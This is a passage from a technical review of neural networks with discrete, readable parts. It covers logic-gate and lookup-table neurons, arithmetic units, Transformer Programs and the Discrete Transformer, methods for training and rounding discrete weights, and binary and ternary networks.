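A two-input gate is the smallest case of a lookup-table neuron, which stores an output bit for every combination of its input bits. With k inputs, the table has 2ᵏ rows. Lampert reports controllers that use tables with up to six inputs to run simulated walking robots. A six-input table has 64 rows, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible functions, or about 18 billion billion. Only a handful have ordinary names such as AND, OR and majority. The neuron is as discrete as a gate, and anyone can look up its output for a given input, but usually no single word describes its function. Lampert credits these controllers with only "elementary interpretability", such as showing which cut-offs they use.

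Benamira and colleagues derive each neuron's logical formula after training. Each neuron takes at most nine bits and outputs one. Its internal weights are real-valued, but a computer can try every input combination, at most 512, and record the outputs in a truth table. A standard algorithm then turns the table into the shortest equivalent DNF.

In the four-input example, the output is 1 in only one row of the table, where the first three inputs are 0 and the last is 1. When the four inputs are whether someone is married, went to university, was born in the US and was born in the UK, the neuron means "born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and did not go to university". Because nobody is born in both countries, "not born in the US" is redundant, and the method can drop it. The resulting clause is as readable as any in an AND neuron. But the design doesn't guarantee a short DNF. For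 instance, a nine-input table that computes XOR needs 256 clauses, and a reader would have to recognise them as XOR.

### Sums, products and other arithmetic

An AND of bits is the same as their product, so a network can move from logic to arithmetic with little change. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, defined a multiplication unit that computes

output = ∏ᵢ (wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ)

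With inputs 3, 5 and 2 and weights 1, 0 and 1, the factors are 3, 1 and 2. The output is 6, which is x₁ × x₃. An excluded input becomes 1 because a 0 would make the whole product 0, as *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) explains. Each factor is a rearrangement of the factor 1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) in Payani and Fekri's AND neuron. The two designs differ only in that the AND neuron takes bits instead of numbers.

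The formula also shows why the weights have to end up at 0 or 1. If the weight on the 5 were 0.5, its factor would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3 and the output would be 18, which is neither the product without the 5 (6) nor the product with it (30).

Madsen and Johansen's addition unit computes a sum, with weights of 1 to add an input, −1 to subtract it and 0 to ignore it. Stacking the units gives longer expressions. *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity* (2022) gives the example (x₁ + x₂) × (x₃ − x₄), which takes two addition units, with the weights 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, −1, and a multiplication unit that multiplies their results. For inputs 2, 3, 7 and 4, it outputs 5 × 3 = 15.

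*Rodent* (2019) uses such units to find differential equations. In one of its examples, the addition unit's weights are 2 and 1, and the network computes 2x₁ + x₁x₂. Because the network outputs the sum itself, the weight of 2 means "twice x₁" whatever the other weights are. The festival neuron's weights were hard to read because that neuron compared their sum with a threshold.

These two units can't express division, according to *Neural Power Units* (2020). Equation learners offer a wider range of operations. In the version that *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) describes, each neuron has one fixed function, either passing on its input, taking the sine or cosine, or multiplying two inputs. An extension adds division, but only in the output layer, as *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* (2023) notes. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression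 in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2019) describes such networks as less general than conventional programs that search for formulas, but able to represent most functions common in science and engineering.

Equation learners use named operations but don't restrict weights to 0 or 1. Before each operation, a linear layer combines all the previous layer's outputs using real-valued weights. A neuron might compute sin(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), which is easy to read, or the sine of a sum of twenty terms. The operation is a sine in both cases, so readability depends on how many weights end up at zero. Petersen and colleagues mention a variant by Chen that comes closer to satisfying both restrictions, because each arithmetic operation selects its inputs from the previous layer's outputs.

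Sums can also count conditions. In *NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021), a neuron compares each input with that input's own threshold and then adds up the resulting 0s and 1s. The paper's example is a standard test problem where the answer is yes if exactly two of six attributes equal 1. One neuron counts the attributes that equal 1. Two more check whether the count is at least two and whether it is at most two, and the output neuron requires both. As a DNF, "exactly two of six" takes 15 clauses of six conditions each. In general, however, the last layer of a NEWRON network multiplies each condition by a real-valued factor, so the reader must again add up weights.

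### Transformers that turn into programs

The designs described so far take a fixed list of inputs. Language models process sequences of tokens (words, characters or numbers), and most use an architecture called the transformer, which represents each token by a list of numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from one position to another, and small feed-forward networks process each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, all these components read from and write to the same list, so their results overlap.

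In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote programs by hand and compiled them into a transformer. They know what every connection does because they designed it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained a restricted transformer that a computer can translate into equivalent Python code.

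In a Transformer Program, the list of numbers is divided into named variables, such as the token and its position. Each component writes its result to a new variable. To read a variable, it uses a row of 0/1 weights containing a single 1. An attention head reads one variable at the current position and another at the positions it might copy from. A table of 0s and 1s, with a single 1 in each row, specifies which value of the second variable matches each value of the first. The head then copies a third variable from the nearest matching position, or from the start of the sequence if there is no match. Another type of head counts the matches. The feed-forward networks act as lookup tables, usually with two input variables.

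In one of the tasks, the network reads alternating letters and digits, then a final letter, and has to output the digit that followed that letter earlier on. For b3c4a3c, the answer is 4. The trained program uses two heads. The first copies the previous token to each position:

| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first head | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

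The second head takes the current letter, c, and finds the position where the first head's output is also c. It then copies the token at that position, which is 4. This program was right on every test sequence, and its whole method can be described in two sentences.

Most programs are more complicated. Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven tasks on short sequences, and Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated these and added two more. Both counted the share of individual output tokens that were correct, but Lee and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if all of it was. The figures are percentages for the best models:

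| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
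| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.1 | 2.7 |
| Add two numbers, with position hints | – | 91.5 | 39.7 |

The programs do well on the first six tasks and badly on the other three, where they get a much larger share of tokens right than of whole answers. Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting they tried. They attribute the gap more to training than to the restrictions, because a person can write a perfect Transformer Program for many of the tasks.

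The learned programs also tend to be longer than handwritten ones. A handwritten sorting program needs two layers and one attention head, whereas the best learned model had three layers with eight heads each. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller learned sorting program, about 300 lines long, and found that it was a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one head looks for a 1 if the position is early in the sequence and for a 4 if it is late, and its result makes those outputs more likely.

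They also tried real text, marking the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. The program scored 76.1 on F1, a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. To handle 10,000 words, it sorted them into learned categories. One category contains "at" and "In", and a word that follows one of its members is more likely to be marked as a place. The categories have no names, so the reader has to infer what each one means from its list of words.

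The last layer is the one part that isn't discrete. It multiplies each variable's contribution by real-valued weights and picks the answer with the highest total. Lee and colleagues traced an error to these weights. For the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a program had to rank the tokens by frequency, which gives 4, 3, 1. It answered 4, 4, 1. One head had correctly counted four 4s, but the last layer used this count badly when choosing the second token:

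| Contribution to the second token's score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| This count | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Without the count, the correct answer would have been slightly ahead of 4. The count has a clear meaning, but the −8.58 and −1.45 do not. The program has 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could explain this error but did not work out the whole ranking method.

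In a simpler case, reading the code helped. A program that counts occurrences was perfect on its test sample, but it output "six" when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had required that answer and the last layer had no label for it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible sequences of up to seven tokens, whereas an earlier model had failed on 42 of them.

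### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, whose variables are numbers rather than categories. The components again use weights that settle on a single variable to read. Attention heads only copy numbers between positions, and small networks, usually with two inputs and one output, do all the arithmetic.

These small networks have ordinary real-valued weights, so they start without named operations. After training, a program searches for a short formula that reproduces each network's recorded outputs. A separate test checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the most recent numbers.

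One task is the XOR of the current bit, x, and the previous bit, p. The recovered program first computes

v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

and then adds up −0.56v, 0.17x and two copies of p with weights of 0.10 and 0.07. None of these numbers means anything by itself. Multiplied out, they give about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01, and Zhang and colleagues arrive at x + p − 2xp, which is XOR written as arithmetic. The readable operation emerges only after simplification, and it is spread over a small network and the last layer.

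The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, was perfect on 21. The Discrete Transformer's accuracy was 99% on adding binary numbers, 98% on checking brackets, 67% on the div_3 task and 2% on the physics task magnetic. It also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillation, with typical errors below 0.01; MIPS cannot do tasks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the results show only how often the method finds a formula when a suitable one exists.

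The Python code of a Transformer Program matches its network exactly. The Discrete Transformer's formulas are only fitted to a sample of what its small networks do, so Rudin's warning about explanations added after training applies again. The risk that a formula misdescribes its network is smaller than usual, because each formula takes only two inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also changed which formula the network learned. To find the larger of two numbers, x and p, the network normally computes p + ReLU(x − p). When they removed the small networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. In a task about a spring, the network usually learns yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two previous outputs, yₜ₋₁ and yₜ₋₂, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting for yₜ₋₁ in the first equation gives the second, so both are correct, but a reader could easily take them for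 different laws.

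## How can a network with discrete parts be trained?

Ordinary training uses gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, but a 0/1 weight can only jump between its two values. The choice between AND and XOR has the same problem, because a gate can't change gradually from one to the other. Trying every setting also soon becomes infeasible. The 40 one-bit weights in Wright's coat example have about 1.1 trillion possible settings, and each extra weight doubles that number.

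### The hardness of finding 0/1 weights

Training even a single neuron can be hard. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved that it is NP-hard to find 0/1 weights and a threshold with which a threshold neuron gives the right answer on every example in a list. An algorithm that did this efficiently in every case would also yield efficient algorithms for many notoriously difficult problems, such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

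With real weights the task is much easier. Each example becomes one inequality. For instance, if x₁ and x₃ are true and the answer should be 1, then w₁ + w₃ must reach the threshold. Linear programming solves these inequalities efficiently. But the solution may have weights like the festival neuron's 6, 2 and 2, and there is no general way to round those to 0s and 1s while keeping the answers right.

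The 0/1 weights alone don't make training hard, because a single AND is easy to find. A learner can include every condition that is true in all the positive examples, then check that the AND gives 0 on all the negative ones. If it doesn't, no AND fits the examples, since any other AND that is true in all the positive examples uses only some of these conditions and is therefore true whenever this one is. Pitt and Valiant showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again for an OR of two ANDs, where the learner must also decide which positive examples each AND should cover.

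NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method may still succeed on most real data. But none of the methods below is guaranteed to find fitting weights quickly whenever they exist.

### Mixing all 16 gates

The most common approach is relaxation, which replaces the discrete choice with a smooth function. Petersen and colleagues relax their logic-gate networks in two steps. First, they let signals take values between 0 and 1 and treat these values as probabilities. Each gate then outputs the probability that its result is 1, assuming its inputs are independent. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these give 0.18, 0.92 and 0.74.

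Second, every neuron computes all 16 gates at once and outputs a weighted average:

output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / (e^(w₁) + e^(w₂) + … + e^(w₁₆))

Here f₁ to f₁₆ are the relaxed gates and w₁ to w₁₆ are real numbers that training adjusts. The second formula, softmax, turns any 16 numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A neuron that is half AND and half OR outputs 0.55 for the inputs above. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent shifts some of AND's share to OR.

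Hardening then keeps only the gate with the largest share in each neuron. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the discretisation gap. Petersen and colleagues found a gap below 0.1% on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The gap was small because most neurons had already converged to one gate.

Deeper networks fare worse. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace part of the problem to the 16 shares themselves, which overlap. Their example is a neuron with a share of 0.4 for the gate that copies a, 0.3 for the gate that copies b, and 0.3 for OR:

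| a | b | Mixture | Copy a | a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron behaves most like OR, but hardening picks "copy a" because it has the largest share. The repair is to learn the four outputs in the truth table directly, with one number between 0 and 1 for each row:

output = (1 − a)(1 − b)r₀₀ + (1 − a)b·r₀₁ + a(1 − b)r₁₀ + ab·r₁₁

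Hardening rounds each r to the nearer of 0 and 1. In the example, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, the truth table of OR. Four numbers can still describe any of the 16 gates.

The original version also weakens the gradient. Every gate has an opposite, such as AND and NOT AND, and when the shares start out random, their contributions largely cancel. The gradient shrinks further with each layer, and in a 40-layer network it fell to about 10⁻³⁴. Using four numbers per gate is not enough, since the gradient still fell to 10⁻¹⁶. Rüttgers and colleagues therefore also adopt a starting point from later work by Petersen's group, in which each gate's output is close to a copy of its first input, so that signals can travel through the whole network.

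They tested the combination on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. One test used a network that applied its circuits across the image and was five times as deep as usual. After hardening, the new version was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the old one. Before hardening, the old version had trailed by only a few percent, so most of the difference came from the discretisation gap.

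### Learning the wiring as well

Petersen and colleagues leave the wiring random. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) and *LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) train the wiring with a second softmax. Each gate input receives a weighted average of several candidate signals from the previous layer, and hardening keeps the candidate with the largest weight. Both groups reached 98.45% accuracy on MNIST with 8,000 gates, though Fojcik and colleagues enlarged the training set tenfold with distorted copies of the images. Networks with fixed random wiring had needed 384,000 gates to reach 98.47%.

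Learning the wiring adds another discrete choice, which can make training fail. When Mommen and colleagues made every possible connection trainable and kept the usual step size for gradient descent, accuracy fell from 98% with one layer to 15% with six. Making the steps ten times as large helped most. They also made the network use its discrete choices during training, and removed the two constant gates from all layers but the last, because a gate that always outputs the same value passes no information on.

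After these changes, the accuracy gap between the soft and hardened versions depended mainly on layer width. On MNIST, with one to six layers, the gap was between 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points for layers of 1,000 gates and at most 0.1 for layers of 8,000. Mommen and colleagues compare the best test accuracy each version reached during training, and the two may have peaked at different times.

The gap returned when six-input lookup tables replaced the two-input gates. Each table works like the four-number gate but has 64 numbers. With all connections trainable, rounding the table entries lowered accuracy by 0.1 points in a one-layer network and by 5.5 points in a six-layer one, from 99.2% to 93.7%. Many entries did not approach 0 or 1 on their own, and using discrete values during training did not help. Learning a truth table row by row prevents the wrong choice among overlapping gates, but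 it doesn't ensure that training brings every entry close to 0 or 1.

### Relaxations that harden without error

Wright avoids the discretisation gap by choosing relaxed operations that always agree with their discrete versions. Hardening a number turns it into true if it is above 0.5 and false otherwise. A relaxed operation is hard-equivalent to a logical one if hardening its output gives the same result as hardening its inputs and then applying the logical operation. This must hold for all inputs between 0 and 1 except exactly 0.5.

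The product fails this test. Two inputs of 0.6 both count as true, so their AND should be true, but 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which hardens to false. The relaxed AND in Petersen and colleagues' networks has this flaw, which is harmless only if the signals end up close to 0 or 1.

Taking the smaller of the two inputs passes the test, because the minimum is above 0.5 exactly when both inputs are. For example, the minimum of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6. But the minimum is bad for training because only the smallest input gets a gradient. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.9, a small change in the 0.9 has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and nothing upstream is updated through it. In an AND of 100 inputs, 99 would get no gradient.

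Wright's solution, margin packing, starts from the minimum and lets the other inputs move the result, but never across 0.5. Let r be the minimum and m the average of all the inputs. Then:

- if r is above 0.5, the output is 0.5 + m(r − 0.5)
- otherwise, the output is r + m(0.5 − r)

For inputs of 0.6 and 0.9, r is 0.6 and m is 0.75, so the output is 0.575. Raising the 0.9 to 1 raises the output to 0.58, so both inputs now have a gradient. For 0.2 and 0.9, the output is 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.365, which still counts as false. Because m is a fraction, the output stays on the same side of 0.5 as r.

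The same recipe works for OR if r is the maximum. For majority, the training program sorts the inputs and uses the middle one. With inputs of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, the middle value is 0.4, which correctly counts as false because only one of the three inputs is true. Sorting makes majority slower to train than AND and OR, but it avoids the trillions of clauses that a majority of 50 inputs would otherwise need.

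Exact hardening makes the network harder to train. In an AND of n inputs whose minimum is r, the gradient for every other input is the distance from r to 0.5, divided by n. With r at 0.6 and 100 inputs, that is 0.001. Values that count as true also move closer to 0.5 with each successive AND, which shrinks the gradient further. If all the inputs are 0.6, the first layer outputs 0.56, the second about 0.534 and the third about 0.518.

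Wright also uses margin packing only partly in his trainable neurons. An AND neuron uses it to combine each weight with its input, but then takes a plain minimum over the results. Only the input with the lowest result gets a gradient at any moment, which is the problem margin packing was meant to solve.

His starting weights reflect how delicate this is. In one experiment, about 99% of the AND weights start at 0.3 and the rest at 0.501. Almost every input therefore starts out excluded, and the few included ones drop out if their weights fall by only 0.001.

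### Using discrete values during training

Wright's last layer hardens its inputs before the program computes the error. Otherwise, training might push a correct output from 0.51 to 0.52, which improves no answer and may make another one wrong. Hardening has no useful gradient, so he uses a straight-through estimate. The network computes its output with the hardened value, but the backward calculation of gradients treats the value as if hardening had not changed it.

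The same method can train a 0/1 weight. Suppose the program stores a weight as 0.4, which the network rounds to 0. If the gradient indicates that the weight should be larger, the stored number might rise to 0.45 and then 0.52, at which point the network uses 1 instead. Strictly speaking, the gradient is wrong, because the network's output did not change as the stored number rose from 0.4 to 0.45. The method works to the extent that many such small updates add up to a sensible switch between 0 and 1. Wright uses the estimate only in the last layer so that its errors don't accumulate through the network.

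Mommen and colleagues use the straight-through estimator for both gates and wiring. Each neuron computes with the gate and connections that currently have the most weight, while the gradients come from the softmax mixtures, so the alternatives can still gain weight. Most of the improvement came from using the estimator for the wiring. Without it, a network can rely on a blend of several connections that no single connection can replace.

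Straight-through estimates work better for some operations than others. If an AND neuron multiplies its inputs, the gradient for each input is the product of the others. When the values are exactly 0 or 1 and at least two inputs are 0, every one of these products is 0, so no input gets a gradient signal. The Rule-based Representation Learner, the model with layers of ANDs and ORs and a linear last layer, instead uses gradient grafting, introduced in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang et al., 2021).

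Gradient grafting runs a discrete and a continuous version of the network side by side. It uses the discrete version's output to calculate an error signal, which gives the size of the error and the direction the output should move. It then uses the continuous version to calculate how each weight should change to move the output that way. For example, suppose the right answer is 1, the continuous version outputs 0.7 and the discrete version outputs 0. With squared error, ordinary training would use an error signal of 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6. Grafting uses 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, because the discrete version, the one people will read, is completely wrong. If the discrete version output 1, the signal would be 0.

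### Rounding one weight at a time

Perreault and colleagues make the discrete choices only after training, using a more careful method than rounding every weight at 0.5. Simple rounding ignores the combined effect of the weights. For example, if an AND neuron has five weights of 0.4 and all five inputs are absent, the formula given earlier puts its output at 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Rounding would turn all five weights into 0, and the neuron would output 1 for every input.

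Their most reliable procedure starts at the last layer and goes through its weights in decreasing order of absolute value. For each weight, it measures the error on the whole training set with the weight at 0 and with it at 1 (or −1, if the weight is negative). It permanently sets the weight to the value with the lower error before moving to the next one, and when the layer is done, it moves to the layer below. Later decisions can therefore make up for earlier ones. When several conditions are needed together, removing them one by one should eventually raise the error enough that the procedure keeps one.

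The procedure then briefly retrains the parameters that remain continuous, such as the cut-offs for numerical features. Next, it prunes the network by trying to remove each remaining weight and keeping every removal that doesn't increase the error, repeating this until nothing changes. Finally, it recalculates each rule's bias from the training data.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step without looking ahead. It can miss two changes that would help only if made together, and pruning can't restore a condition it has deleted. The procedure also needs two passes over the data for each nonzero weight, or 20,000 passes for a network with 10,000 such weights. Because it measures error on all the training data, including the part set aside for validation, none of that data is left for an independent check of the rounded rules.

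Rounding can only select from what training has produced, so Perreault and colleagues also try to supply good candidates. Their network has room for 128 rules. When a rule stops contributing, it also stops getting a gradient, so the program replaces it with a new random rule after each pass through the data. This effectively combines gradient descent with a random search for promising starting points.

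### Projections in place of gradients

Elser and Lal train networks without gradients by searching for weights that satisfy a set of conditions exactly. They write true and false as +1 and −1. Each neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum, and on every training example that sum must be at least a certain distance, called the margin, from zero.

The margin forces the neurons to become simple gates. The squared weights of a neuron with m inputs must add up to m, and Elser and Lal set the margin at √(m/σ), where σ is a number they choose. Suppose n of the inputs are relevant, and the smallest of their weights, ignoring signs, has size s. Because that input is relevant, flipping it changes the output for some setting of the others. The flip moves the sum by 2s, from one side of zero to the other, so at least one of the two sums lies within s of zero. The margin therefore can't be larger than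 s. Since the squared weights add up to m, s can't be larger than √(m/n). Together, these limits mean that n is at most σ.

With σ = 3, at most three inputs can be relevant:

- With one relevant input, the neuron copies it or negates it.
- Two relevant inputs are impossible. If their weights differ in size, the larger always decides, and if they are equal, the sum can be zero.
- With three, the limits leave no slack. All three weights must have the same size and the rest must be 0, which makes the neuron a majority of three, with a minus sign for each negated input.

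Every neuron also has an input fixed at −1. A positive weight on this input turns the majority into an AND of the other two inputs, and a negative weight turns it into an OR. The limit is guaranteed only if each neuron receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training.

To find such weights, the method gives every neuron a separate copy of its inputs, weights and output for every training example. These copies must satisfy two constraints. Constraint A requires each copy to work by itself, with the right sign and a large enough margin. Constraint B requires the copies to agree, so a neuron's weights must be the same for all examples and its output must equal what the next layer receives.

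Each constraint is easy to satisfy alone. For any list z of all these numbers, a short calculation gives the nearest list that satisfies A, written P_A(z), and another gives the nearest list that satisfies B, written P_B(z). These are projections. Simply alternating between them tends to get stuck where the two constraints almost meet but don't. Elser and Lal instead update z by the rule

new z = z + β[P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z)]

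where β is a step size, usually 0.2. If the two projected lists coincide, z stops moving and the shared list solves the problem. At a near miss, the difference between them stays above zero, so each step carries z further along until it leaves the trap. There is no proof that this always ends in a solution, and Elser and Lal point out that one can pose NP-complete problems in the same form.

The smallest test was the multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 3, written in binary. The network had three layers of four neurons. Training turned three neurons into copies, eight into ANDs and one into an OR. The circuit shows, for instance, that the last bit of the product is the AND of the last bits of the two factors, so a product is odd only if both factors are. An exhaustive search found that eight gates suffice, one fewer than the nine ANDs and ORs in the trained network. Raising σ to 5 produced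 a network with only nine neurons, but three of them each computed the majority of five inputs, so the smaller network was not clearly easier to read.

### Recovering a circuit from examples

In a harder test, Elser and Lal generated two random circuits, each with 32 input bits, 32 output bits and five layers. Half of the nodes, on average, copied a bit from the layer below. The rest were ANDs and ORs in one circuit and majorities of three in the other, with random negations. The method had to reproduce each circuit's behaviour from examples, without knowing how the layers were wired.

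A circuit this simple can be determined from few examples, even though there are over four billion possible inputs. Elser and Lal estimate that about 1,868 bits of information specify it. Each example supplies 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit, so the minimum is roughly 176 and 132 examples, respectively. The results fit this estimate. With 128 examples, accuracy on new inputs stayed well below 100%. With more than 256, it was approaching 100% when they stopped training after a million steps.

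Gradient descent did not get there. On the majority circuit, an ordinary ReLU network with 256 examples learned the training set perfectly but got only 74% of the output bits right on new inputs, and all 32 bits right less than 0.25% of the time. Elser and Lal also tried four variants, with these percentages of bits correct on new inputs:

| Network trained by gradient descent | 128 examples | 512 examples |
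|---|---|---|
| Real weights, step activations with straight-through estimates | 69.21 | 84.83 |
| Real weights, smooth S-shaped activations | 72.67 | 78.60 |
| Two-valued weights, ReLU | 69.45 | 71.47 |
| Two-valued weights and step activations | 66.27 | 66.36 |

The two networks with two-valued weights had the worst results with 512 examples. Their weights can be positive or negative but never zero, so every neuron uses all its inputs, whereas each gate in the hidden circuit uses at most three of 32.

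The projection method had an advantage in this comparison because its network had the right number of layers, the right width and a limit of three inputs per gate, so the true circuit was among the few it could represent. A logic-gate network would have shared much of that advantage, but none was included among the baselines. The experiment shows that projections can find a discrete circuit where standard gradient training fails, but not how they compare with the relaxations designed for such circuits.

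In a further test, the timing of a restriction mattered. The task was to learn one update of 16 cells in Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which every cell in a row updates by the same rule. Each cell's new value is x XOR (y OR z), where y is the cell itself and x and z are its left and right neighbours. The projection method could learn this from about 96 examples. Gradient descent also reached 100% on new inputs once Elser and Lal added a penalty that favoured a few large weights per neuron. The network fitted the training data first and simplified its weights later. When they instead cut every neuron to three nonzero weights after each step, the network got at most about 66% of the bits right, even on its training data.

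Even with the penalty, gradient descent failed on the random circuits and on two successive updates of Rule 30. The projection method also has practical limits. It needs a copy of the whole network for every example it is working on, and real data often have no exact solution, in which case it can only find the closest approximation.

Its weights also need some interpretation before they become gates. In the random circuits, some layers have two nodes that always carry the same bit, and a neuron above them can divide its weight between the two without changing its output. A program has to detect such duplicates before it can replace the weights with 1, −1 and 0. A single network may also contain different formulas for the same function. In one that had learned Rule 30, two output neurons used different formulas that are both correct in all eight cases. One used the XOR written out in ANDs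 and ORs, and the other computed the majority of NOT majority(x, y, z), (NOT x AND y) and (x OR z).

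## Are binary weights alone, or sparse weights alone, enough?

Training is harder when both the weights and the operations must be discrete, so a single restriction would be preferable if it were enough. Two large families of networks restrict only the weights. Binarised networks allow only weights of −1 and +1, usually to save memory. Sparse networks set most weights to exactly zero and leave the rest as real numbers. In both, a neuron still adds up its weighted inputs and has no named operation.

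### What a weight of −1 or +1 can't do

Unlike 0/1 weights, weights of −1 or +1 can't exclude an input. For example, a neuron might have the weights +1, −1, −1, +1, +1 and inputs that are also −1 or +1. Each weight times its input gives +1 if the two match and −1 if they don't. For the inputs +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, three match and two don't, so the total is +1. The neuron therefore counts how many inputs match its weights and outputs 1 if enough do.

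This description is short and exact, and every input counts equally, unlike in the festival neuron. But the pattern has to cover every input. The neuron is a vote unless its threshold makes it an AND or an OR of all its inputs, some of them negated. A vote among hundreds of inputs has far too many clauses to list.

Ternary networks add 0 to the permitted weights, so they can exclude inputs. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, gives the rules that two language-model designs, BitNet and BitNet b1.58, use to make their weights discrete. The binary rule subtracts the average weight and keeps only the sign. The ternary rule divides by the average size of the weights, then rounds to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1. For four weights whose average is 0 and whose average size is 0.65:

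| Stored weight | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +1 | +1 |
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |

The binary rule gives the −0.2 as much influence as the −1.1, while the ternary rule drops the −0.2. The neuron still sums the three remaining inputs.

### Addition on a clock

Li tested whether a transformer with discrete weights learns a more readable method for addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more.

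Earlier researchers had found that ordinary one-layer transformers do something quite different. They treat each number as a position on a clock face with 113 hours. An embedding table, which converts each number into a list of real values, stores the positions as sines and cosines. The network then combines the two rotations with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

where a and b now stand for angles. Going all the way round the clock leads back to the start, so the remainder comes out without any subtraction. The network uses a few clocks that turn at different speeds and picks the answer that fits them best.

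Li hoped that discrete weights would produce a discrete method, closer to the one a person would use. But his binary network showed the same wave patterns at a few frequencies as the full-precision network, both in its embedding table and in its outputs. It was also noisier. A simple function of a single frequency accounted for most of a typical neuron's behavior in the full-precision network, but for less of it in the binary one. The ternary network fell in between. Li concludes that the discrete networks were, if anything, harder to interpret.

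However, Li could not get the network to train with a binarised embedding table or output layer, so he left both at full precision. The waves he found in the table are therefore stored as real numbers, and the discrete layers receive them as input rather than computing them. He also tried only one toy task and the most basic form of straight-through training. He did not establish exactly which method the networks had learned, and other researchers had shown that transformers can solve this task in several ways, sometimes using more than one in parallel.

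He gives two reasons to expect the same result elsewhere. The first is that a full-precision network can already use weights of −1 and +1 if they help, so restricting it to them is unlikely to produce a better method. This has little bearing on readability, because a restriction is meant to rule out unreadable methods that work equally well. The second, more relevant reason is that training still follows gradients through stored real numbers, so it is unlikely to reach a fundamentally different, discrete algorithm.

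Like Li's toy model, the model in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) uses real-valued embeddings. Its ternary weights take about 1.58 bits each, but its embedding table for 248,320 tokens is stored at 16 bits. The whole file averages about 6.47 bits per parameter.

### Turning threshold neurons into decision diagrams

A vote that is impractical to write as a list of clauses can still have a compact, exact form as a decision diagram. This is a flowchart in which each node checks one input and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path checks the inputs in the same order and ends at an answer, and paths that need the same remaining checks merge.

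Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile whole networks into diagrams of this kind. "Binary" in their title refers to the signals, since the inputs and the neurons' outputs are 0 or 1 but the weights are real numbers. One of their neurons outputs 1 when

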